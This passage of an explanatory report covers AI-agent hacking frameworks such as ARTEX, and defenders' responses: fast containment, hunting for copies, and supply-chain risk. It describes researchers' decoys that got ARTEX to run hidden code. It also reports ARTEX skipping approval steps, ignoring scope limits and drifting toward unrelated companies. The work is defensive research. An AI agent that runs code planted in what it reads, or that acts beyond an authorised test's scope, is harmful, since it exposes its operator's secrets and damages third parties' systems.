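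Much of the alert is about giving an intruder less to reach. It advises organisations to take machines off the public internet where they can, and to install security updates promptly, starting with those that fix the most dangerous flaws. They should require a second proof of identity that a fake website can't capture, such as a physical security key. Accounts should have only the permissions they need, and barriers inside the network should limit how far an intruder can get from one machine.

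If the college had stopped guests from reading documents on the print server, for example, the agent could not have reached the file that way, no matter which package the attacker used. In the Italian case, the agents used a breached machine to reach systems that had no direct connection to the internet. Barriers inside a network are meant to prevent this.

Cairn's agents broke into universities through a flaw that had no fix, so updates would not have stopped them. Restricting what the vulnerable medical imaging application could reach would probably have helped more. So CISA's judgement about familiar methods doesn't mean that every familiar defence will always work.

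Google and Mandiant also wrote their October guidance for the frameworks as a group. Cisco Talos points out that defenders may have to detect a break-in before anyone has published indicators for it. It recommends a well-tested response plan and thinks AI could help defenders respond faster and on a larger scale.

According to OffSeq's summary, Unit 42 advises defenders to start by finding their own exposed machines before an attacker does. Unit 42 also suggests giving suspicious visitors generic error messages and quietly slowing their connections. An agent uses each reply to choose its next step, so generic messages give it less information to act on. They may also frustrate legitimate users and programmers trying to find out why something failed.

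Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, wants organisations to go further. Zorz describes his idea of "defensive minimalism" as removing everything an attacker can reach except the functions people need for their jobs. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else mostly faced the same automated scans. Roth argues that cheap agents can examine a small organisation's forgotten websites and old code as persistently as a skilled attacker would.

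If Roth is right, the frameworks change a lot for organisations that relied on being obscure, even if attackers use the same methods as before. His remedy is also harder than it sounds, because somebody has to find the forgotten systems and persuade their remaining users to give them up.

### Why containment has to be fast

Containment means stopping an intruder from getting further, for example by disconnecting a machine or disabling an account. Sabin (2026) reports in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* that AI tools are helping hackers breach corporate networks "in a matter of hours". According to Zorz, an intruder in some attacks can go from an initial foothold to stealing data in minutes.

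Defenders can detect an attack almost immediately and still have too little time to stop it. Roth notes that an alert may take seconds, but "the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour". Suppose an intruder needs three hours to reach an administrator's account and the first alert comes after one hour. If an analyst takes an hour to confirm the alert and managers take another hour to approve a shutdown, they approve it just as the intruder gets the account.

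CISA therefore advises organisations to decide in advance who may take which containment actions, which in the example would avoid the hour of waiting for managers. It also advises testing those actions, because disconnecting the wrong server can halt a hospital's appointments or a company's payroll. CISA also wants staff to practise saving evidence quickly, including copies of disks and memory, because a hurried repair could destroy the record of how the intruder got in.

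People may be too slow even with a good plan. Cisco Talos warns that the frameworks can move too fast for staff to identify, assess and stop an attack in time. Software can disable an account without waiting for anyone, but it will sometimes act on a false alarm. Organisations will probably accept that risk sooner for a single laptop than for a payment system. They also can't count on outside help within three hours, given how busy response firms were that autumn.

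The FBI is also trying to speed up reporting. On 1 December its director, Kash Patel, promoted Countershift, a six-step approach to strengthening defences and keeping essential services running. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, quotes Patel as saying one aim was to get reports of possible intrusions to people who can respond immediately. If an attacker is working through a long list of targets, a quick report may help the next victim even if it doesn't save the first.

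### Finding copies inside an organisation

An organisation can search its own computers, download records and code repositories for all 18 names. This is the best use of the list because the organisation controls what it searches, and employees have little reason to rename a package they installed openly. The 13 packages without documented misuse are just as relevant, since a careless installation of Strix or CAI could cause trouble even if no criminal has used either.

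A few of the names will produce false matches, because Nebula, Shannon and Cairn are ordinary words or surnames and PentestAgent could be either of two projects. The search should also include known forks, such as AntiFox and ScopeWeaver, but it won't find a general coding agent set up for the same work.

A match doesn't prove wrongdoing. Unit 42 recommends that defenders run the same kinds of frameworks on their own systems to find weaknesses before attackers do, so the package may belong to the security team. The important questions are who installed it, where the code came from and what the agent can access.

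### Flaws in ARTEX

Unit 42's recommendation carries some risk, because attackers could use ARTEX against a defender who runs it. NebuSec, an AI security company in San Francisco, built decoy web services and pointed unmodified copies of ARTEX at them. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that the agent ran NebuSec's code in 33 of 36 tests on six decoys, in one case within 27 seconds. A seventh decoy, which NebuSec added later, succeeded in all eight tests.

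NebuSec planted eight direct instructions to run a file, and the agent downloaded seven of the files but ran none. The decoys that worked hid hostile code in ordinary tasks, such as copying a code repository or loading a backup. A penetration testing agent can't easily avoid such tasks because it is supposed to open whatever it finds on a target.

NebuSec's code ran with full control of the container that held ARTEX and the operator's passwords and keys. Kevin Joensen of Baldur Security, a Danish consultancy, reached ARTEX's container by a different method. "ARTEX offers no sandboxing and everything is mashed together," Joensen wrote. He names Strix as a better-built alternative in *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (2026).

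These were small tests. NebuSec chose the scenarios and used two models with different tasks, so 33 out of 36 isn't an estimate of how often the trick would work on real attackers. Joensen documented one successful run with one model, GLM-5.3, after the agent had recognised an earlier version of the trap. Neither team showed that its code could escape the container and reach the host machine.

A third team, Café Security Research, read the source code without running it and found that ARTEX skips the approval step for every agent and enforces the limits of a test only in its own records, not on the commands the agents run. This is a serious weakness for honest testers, because an authorised test could become an intrusion. Joensen noticed ARTEX considering companies that merely resembled the target, and warned that an old internet record could lead it to another company's systems.

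*ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) recommends giving each task a disposable, isolated environment, keeping secrets out of it and restricting its network access. This is good advice for the other packages too, whether or not they share ARTEX's flaws. Researchers haven't published comparable attacks on most of them, perhaps only because nobody has looked as hard.

### Whether quiet projects are riskier

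Runtimewire also claims that copying archived or quiet projects into internal tools creates exposure to supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or services they already trust.

The backdoored copy of ARTEX on Docker Hub shows that the danger is real, and such a copy could do more harm inside a company's network than on a rented server. But the case supports only part of Runtimewire's claim, because somebody else had altered that copy, and users of Autumn-27's original presumably avoided the danger.

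Actively maintained software can be just as dangerous. Trivy, a vulnerability scanner made by Aqua Security, is not on Merket's list. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that customers who fetched certain versions between 19 and 23 March might have exposed their cloud credentials and other secrets. One compromised version was labelled "latest", so automatically fetching the newest release could have affected a team that would have been safe with an old copy.

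Runtimewire's claim is strongest for flaws that nobody fixes. NebuSec and Baldur published their findings on 28 November, seven weeks after Autumn-27 had stopped updating ARTEX. A company with a copy of ARTEX in its internal tools now has to fix the flaws itself or trust the maintainer of a fork. It would face the same choice with CAI if Alias Robotics has indeed archived the free version and someone finds a serious flaw.

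The date of a project's last update is a poor test of whether it is safe to copy. It is more useful to know exactly which version the organisation has, whether anyone has checked it, and who will fix it. Companies often lose track of these details when an employee copies code into an internal tool and then changes jobs.

### Using the flaws against attackers

If a target can run code inside ARTEX, its defender could in principle stop the attack, learn who else the operator was attacking, or read the operator's keys. Joensen also made ARTEX scan itself by setting up a web address that led back to the machine ARTEX was running on. The scan didn't damage the machine, but it used up the AI service the operator was paying for.

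Few organisations should try to break into an attacker's copy. Running code on someone else's computer without permission may be a crime, even if the attack came from that computer. It could belong to an innocent company whose server the attacker hijacked, or to a tester who typed the wrong address. A decoy also works only if the agent visits it, and a fork's maintainer may already have fixed the flaw.

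Defenders can sometimes learn as much by recording what agents send them, as Amazon did with its decoy machines. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how an attacker's ARTEX agent published a fake AI model on 24 November containing a program that stole credentials. Fourteen seconds later, the program ran on the machine that had made it and posted the agent's secrets to Hugging Face, including its database password and the key to its AI service.

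The security company JFrog could then see that the agent was ARTEX and was running on GPT-5.4. Hugging Face removed all 13 of the attacker's projects the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had sent back data from a real victim.
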